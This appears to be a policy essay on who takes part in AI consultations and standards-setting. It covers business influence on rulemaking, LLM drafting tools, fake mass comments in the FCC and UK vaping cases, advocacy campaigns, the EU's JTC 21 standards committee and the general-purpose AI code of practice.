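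An 88% majority should count for more on the copyright question than on a factual one, where one person with good evidence can prove all the others wrong. The copyright question was largely about who should pay whom, which no experiment can answer. When thousands of people say a plan would cost them income, their number is part of the evidence about how much harm it would do. It also bears on whether the plan would work, since an opt-out system relies on cooperation from the people who objected to it.

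Ignoring a large majority also gives people good reason not to bother next time, since they gave up an evening to respond and then saw the government do what it had always intended. Lobbyists will keep responding because it's their job, so a government that repeatedly dismisses lopsided results as mere campaigning could end up hearing mainly from professionals.

A reasonable compromise is to let governments decide against the majority only if they publicly answer its best argument. Governments can also avoid raising false hopes that the most popular option will win. The UK government made its survey look a lot like a ballot by asking people to choose from numbered options and then publishing the percentages.

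On 18 March 2026, the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the 88% majority in the consultation and how much to the campaign outside it. The majority still did not get what it had asked for. In October, the chair of the parliamentary committee on culture wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take, and she asked which minister was responsible.

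The respondents stopped a policy they disliked but have not yet obtained the one they wanted, and creators have kept campaigning for it. A petition from Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and collected over 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at "best practice" on such transparency as part of a review, which falls well short of a legal duty.

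### Do businesses have more influence than other commenters?

Researchers have studied what happens to comments mostly with ordinary US regulations, where they can compare the proposed and final rules and check whose requests the changes match. Their findings differ. Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined eleven rules from three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but she found little evidence that they had undue influence on the results.

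Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used a larger sample for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), with over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They looked at whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Business commenters had a significant influence on the final rules, and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

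The Yackees' study is the stronger of the two because it covers more rules and tests the relationship statistically. The rules it covers averaged fewer than 60 comments each, so its findings probably apply better to obscure rules than to ones that attract thousands of letters. Many AI consultations also draw few comments.

It is less clear why agencies moved towards business. Companies may simply have sent better evidence, such as cost figures that nobody else had. In that case the agencies were following the principle of evidence over votes, and the unfairness lay in who could afford to produce the evidence. Officials may also have feared lawsuits or agreed with the companies from the start. But business influence rose with its share of the comments, which fits poorly with the principle, since repeating a request shouldn't make it more persuasive. One innocent explanation is that each additional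 company also brought new information.

Comments are only part of the contact between companies and regulators. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied US rules on toxic air pollution. Before the environmental agency published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. If such contacts shape the proposal, a study that compares the proposed and final rules will underestimate the influence of business.

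Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI rules. For most AI consultations it would be impossible, because a request for comment or a discussion paper contains no draft rule to compare with a final one. Colombia published both a draft and a final roadmap, but most of the respondents were academics, so anyone comparing the two versions would learn more about the influence of universities than about the influence of business.

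## Do AI writing tools make commenting fairer?

Governments use LLMs to read comments, and the public can use them to write comments. A chatbot can explain a dense notice to someone without a lawyer and draft a comment in the right form. But one person can also use a chatbot to write thousands of comments under other people's names, and governments that try to stop this may shut out some of the people chatbots could help.

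### Which costs an LLM can lower

The tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software can paste NTIA's notice into a chatbot and ask which of the 52 questions bears on her case and what a "dual-use foundation model" is. She can tell her story in Spanish and get back an English draft with the numbering NTIA asked for. She would also need to know whether the landlord's software runs on an open model, and she probably can't find that out from the chatbot.

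The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) describes two more ambitious tools suggested by participants in a discussion. One would interview people aloud and turn their answers into a written comment. The other would read a draft that only states a preference and prompt the writer for the knowledge or experience behind it. RegulationRoom's moderators did much the same by hand, and an LLM could do it far more cheaply.

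Suppose a chatbot cuts the reading from two hours to 30 minutes, and the time to answer three questions from 45 minutes to 15. The illustrator's cost falls from $82.50 to $22.50. With $1,000 at stake, she now needs about a 1 in 44 chance of changing the outcome to break even, instead of 1 in 12. Her real chance is still likely to be much lower than that. The firm with $5 million at stake can use a chatbot too. If its staff finish in four hours instead of 15, the chance it needs falls from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 8,300. Both save nearly three quarters of their costs, so the firm's decision remains far easier than hers. The tool makes the most difference to people who want to comment out of duty or anger but are put off by the time it takes.

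An LLM does little about the other obstacles to commenting. People who haven't heard of a consultation won't ask a chatbot about it. A tool could alert them to calls on topics they care about, but they would first have to sign up for it. A better draft also gives people no reason to believe that officials will act on it. The care worker's employer can still read her comment, however well it is written. If she types her story into a commercial chatbot, she also shares it with the company that runs it. One participant in the GW discussion suspected that the main barriers were the legal nature of rulemaking, its length and complexity, and lack of access, rather than a lack of technology.

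### An experiment with mock comments

The most direct evidence comes from *Whose voice counts? The role of large language models in public commenting* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), which examines whether LLMs would help people without specialised knowledge catch up, or mostly help the well-resourced groups that already dominate US rulemaking. (The study of individuals' letters to OSTP has the same main title but different authors.)

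In a survey experiment, participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, either with help from an LLM or, in the control group, unaided. They reported how easy the writing was and how well they understood the policy. In a second test, reviewers rated the quality of comments written with and without the LLM.

| Measure | Effect of the LLM | Differences by education |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of writing, as participants reported it | Easier | Easier at every level of education |
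| Understanding of the policy, as participants reported it | No improvement | Education was the strongest predictor of understanding |
| Quality of the comment, as reviewers rated it | Higher | Higher at every level, with no group gaining disproportionately |

So the LLM lowered the compliance costs for everyone but did not change how well people understood the issue. A commenter who has to defend what she submitted may not be able to explain her second point if an official calls to ask about it. She may also miss a sentence in the draft that she disagrees with.

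Since no group gained disproportionately, the LLM didn't close the gap in comment quality between more and less educated people. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter more to less educated people, because it could lift their comments over the threshold at which policymakers take them seriously. Whether it does depends on the size of the improvement and the height of the threshold. As an example with invented numbers, suppose officials take a comment seriously if it scores at least 6 points. Without help, less educated people's comments average 4 points and more educated people's average 5, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5.

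| Points the LLM adds to every comment | Less educated people who pass | More educated people who pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 25% | 16 points |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 91% | 98% | 7 points |

If comments improve modestly, many more of the less educated people pass the threshold, but the gap between the groups' pass rates widens. The gap shrinks below its starting size only if the improvement is large enough to get nearly everyone through. The threshold may also rise. If officials have time to read only the best 200 comments and every comment improves by the same amount, they will read comments from the same 200 people as before.

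A survey experiment also can't show who would take part in a real consultation. The participants were given the proposal, so they didn't have to find it. They wrote mock comments, so they didn't have to worry about their employers or wonder whether the government would listen. The reviewers weren't officials deciding whether to change a rule. In real consultations, people also choose whether to use an LLM, and experienced lobbyists may get more out of one than first-time commenters. To measure the effect on participation, an agency could offer a drafting tool to a random half of the people it invites, then compare how many in each half respond and who they are.

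### Whose arguments does an LLM write?

People who ask an LLM for a complete comment without telling it about themselves may get one that expresses opinions they don't hold. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs the proposals from 558 US rulemakings, asked how the rules should change, and compared the responses with real public comments. Depending on the model, 65% to 82% of the LLMs' stylistic features and ways of framing an argument also appeared in real comments on the same proposal, but only 18% to 30% of their specific claims did.

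The missing content was often experience that a nurse or tenant is best placed to describe. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of people's claims but 0.8% of those by GPT-5 mini, one of the OpenAI models in the test. Procedural arguments made up 15.7% of people's claims and 60.3% of the model's. People opposed a proposal outright in 30.4% of their claims, and LLMs in 5.1%. Someone who wants a rule scrapped could therefore end up with a polite letter suggesting amendments, and a summary by the government's own LLM might weaken her objection further.

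Most of the models agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions. When one of Meta's Llama models addressed the same issue as a real comment, it agreed with government bodies 47% of the time and with unions 26% of the time. Part of this gap may reflect the unions' positions, which were also unpopular with other human commenters. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and unions 61%. Newer models are now available, so these percentages probably don't describe today's chatbots.

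Giving a model facts did more to make its claims realistic than telling it to write as a union or an advocacy group, which had little effect. When Spangher and colleagues supplied GPT-5 with evidence drawn from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that real commenters had also made rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. This suggests that a nurse would do better to describe the three occasions when the diagnostic system failed, and ask for help presenting them, than to ask for "a comment from a nurse." The test gave the models no such personal account, so it can't show how faithfully they would have reproduced one.

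### When comments cost almost nothing

Officials can learn something from the number of comments partly because commenting takes effort. By the rule for when taking part is worthwhile, someone who spends $82.50 worth of time on a comment must expect more than $82.50 worth of benefit or satisfaction from it. If an LLM lowers the cost to $22.50, an official can infer only that the writer values commenting at more than $22.50. If a program sends the comment, the official can't infer even that, because there may be no person behind it.

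Fake comments were cheap before chatbots. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). According to The Republic's *NY AG*, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each.

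The campaign used marketing companies, which the attorney general accused of luring people to websites "with freebies, co-opting their identities and fabricating responses", in a statement quoted by WBFO (2021). The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud or were directly involved in it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). On the other side, a 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality was apparently responsible for another 7.7 million fake comments, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

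Britain had a similar case in 2023, when the health department consulted on a "smokefree generation" and on vaping. The department received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and judged 90,835 (76%) to be fraudulent. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that these responses didn't fit the route a person takes through the online form. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

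Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using published reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their work, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more detail. All but two of the fraudulent responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses it accepted supported them.

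The paper doesn't identify the technology behind the fraudulent responses, though some newspapers blamed AI. Those responses left all 27 of the form's boxes for written answers empty, and a short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times without generative AI. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign, but they couldn't tell who was behind it. They also couldn't check the department's classification, because the department refused to release the technical data.

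A little arithmetic shows how few fakes it takes to change a headline. If n real people answer and a share s of them support a proposal, the number of fake objections needed for a tie is

F = n × (2s − 1)

With 27,921 real responses and 79.6% support, the number of fakes needed for a tie, F, is about 16,500 (slightly more if some people were undecided). Whoever sent the fakes used over five times that many. Most AI consultations are far smaller. Even if all 326 people who answered NTIA's call had agreed with each other, 326 fakes would have produced a tie. Those would cost about $160 at 2017 prices, and one person with an LLM could write them in an afternoon, each in different words.

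In principle, a flood of fake comments shouldn't affect a US rule. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get. But reporters and politicians do pay attention to the number. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that figure to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that they tried this on one proposal and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. On another proposal, about research grants and other federal funding, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true number was just over 164,000.

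Officials may also be unable to find out afterwards which comments were real. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, Canary Media reports. A consultant with industry ties had hired an advocacy software company, CiviClick, to deliver them. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people, according to GovTech. If so, 20,000 comments would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable. But when the agency wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Even if those five were a random sample, three out of five is consistent with anything from about 15% to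 95% of the comments being unauthorised.

### Keeping fakes out without losing real people

Agencies can't reliably spot fake comments by reading them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early LLM that wrote far less well than today's models, wrote the other half. On three issues legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on three others they answered the AI-written ones only 2% less often on average.

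Even accurate software for detecting AI-written text wouldn't solve the problem, because a comment can be AI-written and still genuine. An agency that discarded such comments would lose the one from the tenant who dictated her story in Spanish, along with those from the people whose comments improved in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment.

Discounting similar texts has a related flaw, because it may now penalize more honest people than cheats. In Australia, 26% of individual vapers' submissions to one consultation contained template text from a tobacco and vaping industry campaign, according to Davey (2023), but many of those people may well have been real vapers who meant what they sent. Two tenants who ask the same chatbot for help may also get similar drafts without any campaign. Someone who wants to deceive the agency can ask an LLM for a thousand different versions.

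Suspicion that comments come from bots can do harm even if no bots were involved. When vapers objected in large numbers to an EU plan to tax vapes, someone quoted in a Politico newsletter suggested that the European Commission should disregard the results. An opinion piece in The Critic reports that a website sympathetic to vaping then published an analysis of the responses that found no sign of bots. The site had an interest in that conclusion, and part of its evidence was that the responses rarely repeated each other, which proves little now that an LLM can vary its wording. But if the respondents were real, they had spent time on answers that others wanted to discard because there were so many.

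Agencies can instead check whether the commenter is human. Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA, which presents a box to tick and monitors users' behaviour for signs of automation. The Brennan Center notes that reCAPTCHA still creates obstacles for people with visual impairments and collects some data about users. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, quoted in Bot Mutiny, said that every barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part".

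Requiring an account is a greater burden. Taking ten minutes to register and confirm an email address would add 22% to the time for a comment that takes 45 minutes with a chatbot's help, but only about 1% for a 15-hour submission. The requirement would also exclude people without email, and cheats could get around it by opening email accounts in bulk.

Proof of identity would stop more fraud, but only if the agency confirms that the person named on the comment sent it. Checking only that the name and address exist would have let through many of the fake net neutrality comments, which used real people's details. A thorough check would exclude people who lack documents and deter people who fear exposure. A third of the individuals who answered NTIA's call chose to stay anonymous. An agency could check names privately and publish comments without them, but the care worker would have to trust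 it not to leak her name.

The table compares these measures. Nobody seems to have counted how many real people each one turns away, so it rests partly on reasoning.

| Measure | Burden on real people | Fraud it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for technical traces after submission | None when they answer, though officials may wrongly remove people who share a computer | Crude scripts, as in the vaping consultation |
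| CAPTCHA | Seconds for most, but a real obstacle for some disabled people | Simple scripts, though capable AI may get past it |
| Account with a confirmed email address | Several minutes, and impossible without email | Scripts that use invented or stolen addresses |
| Proof of identity | High, especially for people without documents or with reason to fear exposure | Most invented and stolen identities |
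| Discounting similar texts | No extra work, but a sincere comment may count for less | Copied text, but not text that an LLM has varied |
| Asking a sample of commenters whether they wrote | A short reply from a few people | Little directly, but it can reveal stolen identities if enough people answer |

A strict identity check burdens real commenters whether or not there is fraud, so the case for one depends on how much fraud there is. If a check turned away 10% of real commenters, it would have excluded about 33 people from NTIA's call, where there was no known fraud to prevent. It would have excluded about 2,800 from the vaping consultation, where the department caught over 90,000 fakes without it. Most agencies would therefore do better to start with technical traces and ask a sample of commenters to confirm their comments only when something looks wrong. They should also tell people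 whose comments they remove, where they can, because the health department's approach gave wrongly excluded people no obvious way to find out.

This kind of screening will work less well as fakes improve. A program can imitate how a person moves through a form, spread its answers over many internet addresses and fill in all 27 boxes. Small regulators and local councils are the least likely to notice. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a warning from the vaping study that consultations with fewer resources for screening "may be at greater risk of influence".

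Agencies can also collect opinions in ways that are harder to fake. The Brennan Center recommends public hearings, which keep out bots but also exclude many carers and shift workers. It also suggests surveying people whom the government already knows, such as those who have received a public benefit. Such a survey would reach people whose benefits were cut by an algorithm even if they hadn't heard about the consultation, whereas writing tools only help people who already know about it. But an agency can only contact people it has on file, so the survey would miss a tenant whose private landlord uses screening software.

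## Can organisations speak for people who cannot take part themselves?

An organisation can read a consultation document once and answer it on behalf of thousands of people. If a tenants' union does this, its members don't have to follow the Federal Register or learn what a foundation model is. They may not have to give their names either. A care worker can tell her union about the monitoring system at work, and the union can describe it to the government without naming her.

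Suppose n people share the cost of one answer. If it costs F to prepare, and each person also spends time worth m telling the organisation about her experience, the cost per person is

F / n + m

In the earlier example of NTIA's call, a full answer took 15 hours and cost $450. If an organisation's members split that cost and each spends ten minutes on a questionnaire ($5 of their time), the total per person is $50 for ten members, $9.50 for 100 and $5.45 for 1,000. Answering three questions alone costs $82.50, so a shared full answer costs each person less with as few as six members.

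In a large organisation, each member gives up little beyond the ten minutes it takes to answer the staff's questions. The staff could skip the questions, but then they would have to guess what members think. Somebody also has to pay the $450, and Olson's argument applies here too, because tenants who never join the union still benefit from its comment.

### Most US comments come through campaigns

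In *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord analyses 58 million comments on US federal rules posted on Regulations.gov from 2005 to 2020. Organised campaigns targeted only 816 of the 42,426 rulemakings open for comment, or about 2%. Those 816 drew over 99% of the comments, nearly all of them form letters. The other rulemakings received an average of about 13 comments each.

To find the campaigns, Judge-Lord used software that, like a plagiarism detector, compared the comments on each rule in pairs and looked for shared ten-word phrases. A phrase that appeared in 100 or more comments indicated a campaign. He and his research assistants then read at least one comment from every large cluster, identified the organisation behind it, and grouped organisations that wanted the same changes into coalitions.

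Two strangers who quote the same sentence of a proposal would also share a ten-word phrase, so reading the comments by hand matters. A repeat of the study on recent comments might miss campaigns that used an LLM to reword each letter.

Ten organisations generated 44% of all the comments, and 100 generated 75%. Nine of the top ten were environmental groups. Businesses and their associations ran few campaigns, though some were large:

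| Organisation | Rules it lobbied on | Campaigns | Comments it gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 530 | 62 | 5,939,264 |
| Sierra Club (environmental group) | 591 | 110 | 5,111,922 |
| Axcess Financial (payday lender) | 4 | 1 | 695,580 |
| American Petroleum Institute | 399 | 3 | 614,989 |

Judge-Lord's explanation is that companies usually do well when few people are watching, so they gain little by drawing attention to a rule. They tend to run campaigns only after the other side has started one. Advocacy groups have more to gain from publicity, because even a campaign they expect to lose can bring in new supporters and their email addresses.

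Form letters are much like signatures on a petition. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, send an agency a long technical comment while its digital team collects short letters from supporters. The lawyers supply the argument, and the letters show that many people back it. Officials can also learn from the letters how strongly part of the public feels about a rule, which polls rarely cover in enough detail. Some scholars have compared form letters unfavourably with lawyers' comments, or complained that the people who sign them haven't deliberated. Judge-Lord agrees that the letters aren't deliberation, but he doesn't think they are spam either.

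Letters can also test a group's claims about its size, because getting people to write is better evidence of support than membership figures alone. The Poker Players Alliance told the US Treasury that it had more than 840,000 members, but many of them had joined by signing up for a free online game.

If this is right, an agency loses little by reading only one copy of a form letter, as long as it also reads the long comment that goes with it.

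### Whose views do the groups pass on?

Someone who signs a text agrees with it, but may have had no say in writing it and may know little about the rule. In 2016 Axcess Financial had its shop staff collect comments from customers on a proposal to restrict payday loans. Many customers wrote some version of "Do not close this store", and Judge-Lord thinks the staff had told them little about the proposal. One customer wanted to keep receiving loans so that they had time to start paying them back, which is close to the problem the regulator was trying to solve. The customers may well have wanted the shop to stay open, but the company decided what they heard about the proposal and then used their comments to oppose it.

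Groups without a product to sell can be poor representatives too. Cohen and colleagues say that many agencies rely on civil society organisations as their main source of views from outside industry. In technology policy, they argue, many of these groups mostly pass on "elite, credentialed opinions" and do little to amplify the concerns of ordinary people. Groups that do work closely with communities are often small and let better-known organisations decide the message. Others depend mainly on industry money. Cohen and colleagues cite a CNBC report that Google and Amazon had funded a supposedly grassroots group of small business owners that lobbied against tighter oversight of big technology companies.

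Expert opinion is still useful. A lawyer at a digital-rights group probably knows more about tenant-screening software than most tenants do. But she may never have tried to correct a mistake in her own file, so she may not know that the company takes six weeks to reply, by which time the flat has been let to someone else. She also chooses which problems to work on, and if her funders care most about facial recognition, she may work on that before tenant screening.

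The main reply to this objection is that many people would otherwise have nobody to speak for them. Judge-Lord found that over a third of proposed rules on Regulations.gov received no comments and roughly another third received ten or fewer. He argues that even a fairly elite part of the public is probably more representative than the handful of insiders who usually take part.

This is a good reason to listen to such groups, but officials who have heard from a digital-rights lawyer have not necessarily heard from tenants. Officials could ask each organisation how it arrived at its position, how many affected people it consulted and who funds its work. In Canada, OpenMedia could have pointed to its survey of supporters. A think tank might have to say it consulted nobody, though its analysis could still be correct.

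People can rely on an organisation to speak for them only if one exists and has chosen to act. None of the 100 organisations that gathered the most comments in Judge-Lord's data works mainly on digital technology. His data leave out the net neutrality comments, which went through the FCC's own system, and end before chatbots became popular, so the list might look different today. Still, a tenant worried about screening software probably had no equivalent to the several national organisations, with millions of email addresses, that someone worried about a wetland could count on.

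### What repeated consultations demand of small groups

The organisations in the LSE survey of British consultations spent about 37 working days a year on their responses. If a small charity has one policy officer who works 220 days a year, that is about a sixth of her time. For an association with ten policy staff, the same 37 days would be less than 2% of their time.

The requests also overlap. The British organisations received 23.4 a year on average. If every consultation stayed open for 30 days, each organisation would have about two open at any time, or more than five if they all stayed open for 12 weeks. A longer deadline lets the policy officer move the work to a quieter week, but doesn't reduce it. Governments would have to ask fewer or simpler questions, or combine consultations on related topics, to reduce the work.

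Goodwin (2026), in *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy*, writes that small community organisations may lack the technical capacity to work out how a long proposal affects them. Goodwin also notes that industry groups' submissions can push the full record of a rulemaking past 10,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading that record would take 333 hours, or 44 working days, which is more than the average British organisation spent on all its consultations in a year. A charity's policy officer therefore can't check most of what industry groups have told the agency.

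### How Europe writes its AI standards

Helping to write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act is a much larger commitment than answering a consultation. The act sets general duties for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. High-risk systems include many used in workplaces and schools. Engineers and other experts then write standards that turn these duties into detailed requirements. A company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has complied with the part of the law that the standard covers.

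Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for drafting the standards. Their members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. The European Commission described most of the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission formally requests the standards. It did so for AI in 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025.
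2. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in JTC 21's five working groups and try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend and give advice on the law, but don't draft.
3. The committee puts the finished draft out to a public enquiry, and people send comments through their national standards body.
4. The national bodies vote on the standard.
5. The Commission reviews the result. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity apply.

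The public enquiry is the one stage that resembles an open call, because people can comment without belonging to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But each country sets its own deadline, and some fall before the official European one. By this stage, the experts have often argued over the text for years. In late 2025, they were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk-management standard alone.

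### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
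| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

However, the Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group ran from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

These results are closer than they sound. In the campaigners' sample, 45% of people came from outside companies and consultancies. The task group's "more than half" combines four categories, so it doesn't show how many people came from civil society, and some "independents" may be consultants. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, and outsiders can't check the questionnaire because the results are on an internal platform.

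The number of seats is also a poor measure of influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. On the British committee that advises the national delegation, 2 of the 89 members came from civil society. Few members of such committees do much of the work. An officer on one said about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them.

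EU law reserves a role for four organisations, which receive EU grants and speak for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They have no vote, but they can shape a draft while the working groups seek consensus. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management. Other groups, such as the children's charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part without a reserved role.

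The care worker tells her local union, which may tell its national federation, which may tell ETUC, whose representative may raise the problem in a working group. At each step, someone has to decide that her problem matters more than other members' problems. The tenant is worse off because none of the four organisations obviously speaks for her, though the consumer organisation might take up her case.

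The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that companies have the technical expertise and will have to use the standards. That argument is reasonable for questions such as how to record what an AI system does, but less convincing when the experts have to decide how much bias is acceptable in hiring software, because engineering can't settle that.

Large technology companies wanted the JTC 21 committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI. That standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The committee decided to write its own standard on quality management, and the argument delayed the work by more than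 a year. So the largest companies don't always get their way. But the Commission had also judged the international standard unsuitable, and it's hard to tell whether civil society could have won without that judgment.

### What a seat costs

A group that wants to join usually has to pay a membership fee to its national standards body. Experts or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels. JTC 21 has held about three plenary meetings a year since 2021. The 13th, in Copenhagen in November 2025, lasted four days, and around 200 people registered.

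Suppose each trip costs €900 for fares and hotels. Three trips a year cost €2,700, which a medium-sized charity could probably afford. The salary is a much bigger problem. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called it "a full-time job" to collect her organisation's feedback while also taking part in meetings. At €250 a day for 220 days, that job costs €55,000 a year, about 20 times as much as the travel. (The prices and the daily rate are assumptions.)

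The calendar in ETUC's newsletter supports her description. Between 12 December 2025 and 26 February 2026, consultations or ballots were due to close on ten different drafts from JTC 21 and its international counterpart. British organisations spent an average of two working days on a consultation response. At that rate, responding to all ten would take 20 working days out of 11 weeks, not counting meetings. A technical standard probably takes longer than two days to review.

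Newcomers also have to learn how the system works. One expert from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Much of the groundwork happens in international committees, where the four organisations with reserved roles have no automatic right to take part. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in 2024 closely resembled international ones. A group that wanted to influence those standards from the start would have had to pay to attend a second set of meetings.

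Finished standards can cost money to read, too. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the corresponding EU law. The international standards bodies have since gone to court over how the EU applies that ruling.

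Delay makes participation more expensive for small groups. The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025, but by February 2026 it had not cited any. Each extra year costs a charity another €55,000 in the example above. A large company pays more in total because it sends more people, but it can treat the money as an investment in rules that suit its products.

### Keeping the membership secret

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants reveal their clients and release the minutes of meetings. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else attended or whom they work for. Even the internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national body that appointed her.

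The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that releasing their working papers would harm them commercially. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude people who work for AI developers. That is a fair reason to let these people take part, but it does not justify leaving their employers unnamed.

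The law on this is unsettled. The Court of Justice ruled on finished standards but took no position on minutes or lists of participants, as the Ombudsman pointed out in a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). In her November decision, which the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises, she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Until those bodies publish at least the members' affiliations, outsiders can't tell which groups of people have nobody on the committee.

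### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different process for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Because standards would take too long, the AI Act provided for a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the law. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, led the work. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

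This process was much easier to join than JTC 21. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But a large number of participants leaves little time for each. Listening to 1,000 people for three minutes each would have taken the chairs 50 hours.

Companies that develop the models also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the companies would work out the details of the code there while everyone else had only a supporting role. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver defended the first draft, published in November 2024, as an opportunity to get mostly non-European developers to follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they are "uniquely placed to address".

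Regulators have good reasons to talk to developers separately. Developers know which tests they can run on a model, and they may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of 1,000 people. But if a company exaggerates the cost of a test, nobody from outside the industry is there to challenge it. Publishing a summary of each workshop, with trade secrets removed, would let others reply.

Corporate Europe Observatory made its criticism in January 2025, six months before the final code, so it could show that the companies had better access but not that they had used it to weaken the text. A researcher could test whether they did by comparing the successive drafts with what each side asked for, as the Yackees did with US rules.

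Drafting of the code also overlapped with the work on standards. An organisation with one full-time AI expert could follow one process closely or both superficially, while a company like Microsoft, which had at least four people on JTC 21, could easily follow both closely.

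## Should people be paid to take part?

Money could let a small charity hire a second AI expert, or replace the wages a care worker loses when she gives up a shift to write a comment. Some regulators of electricity and telephone companies have had payment schemes for decades. They and other public bodies make three kinds of payment:

| Payment | What it covers | How people claim it | Who usually pays |
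|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Travel, childcare, interpretation | With receipts, or the organiser pays the bill directly | The body that holds the consultation |
| Fees for time | Hours spent at meetings, or on reading and writing | As a fixed sum for taking part, or with a record of hours | The body that holds the consultation |
| Intervenor funding | Lawyers, expert witnesses and staff time in a regulator's formal proceedings | With an application, timesheets and invoices | The regulated companies, which often pass the cost on to customers |

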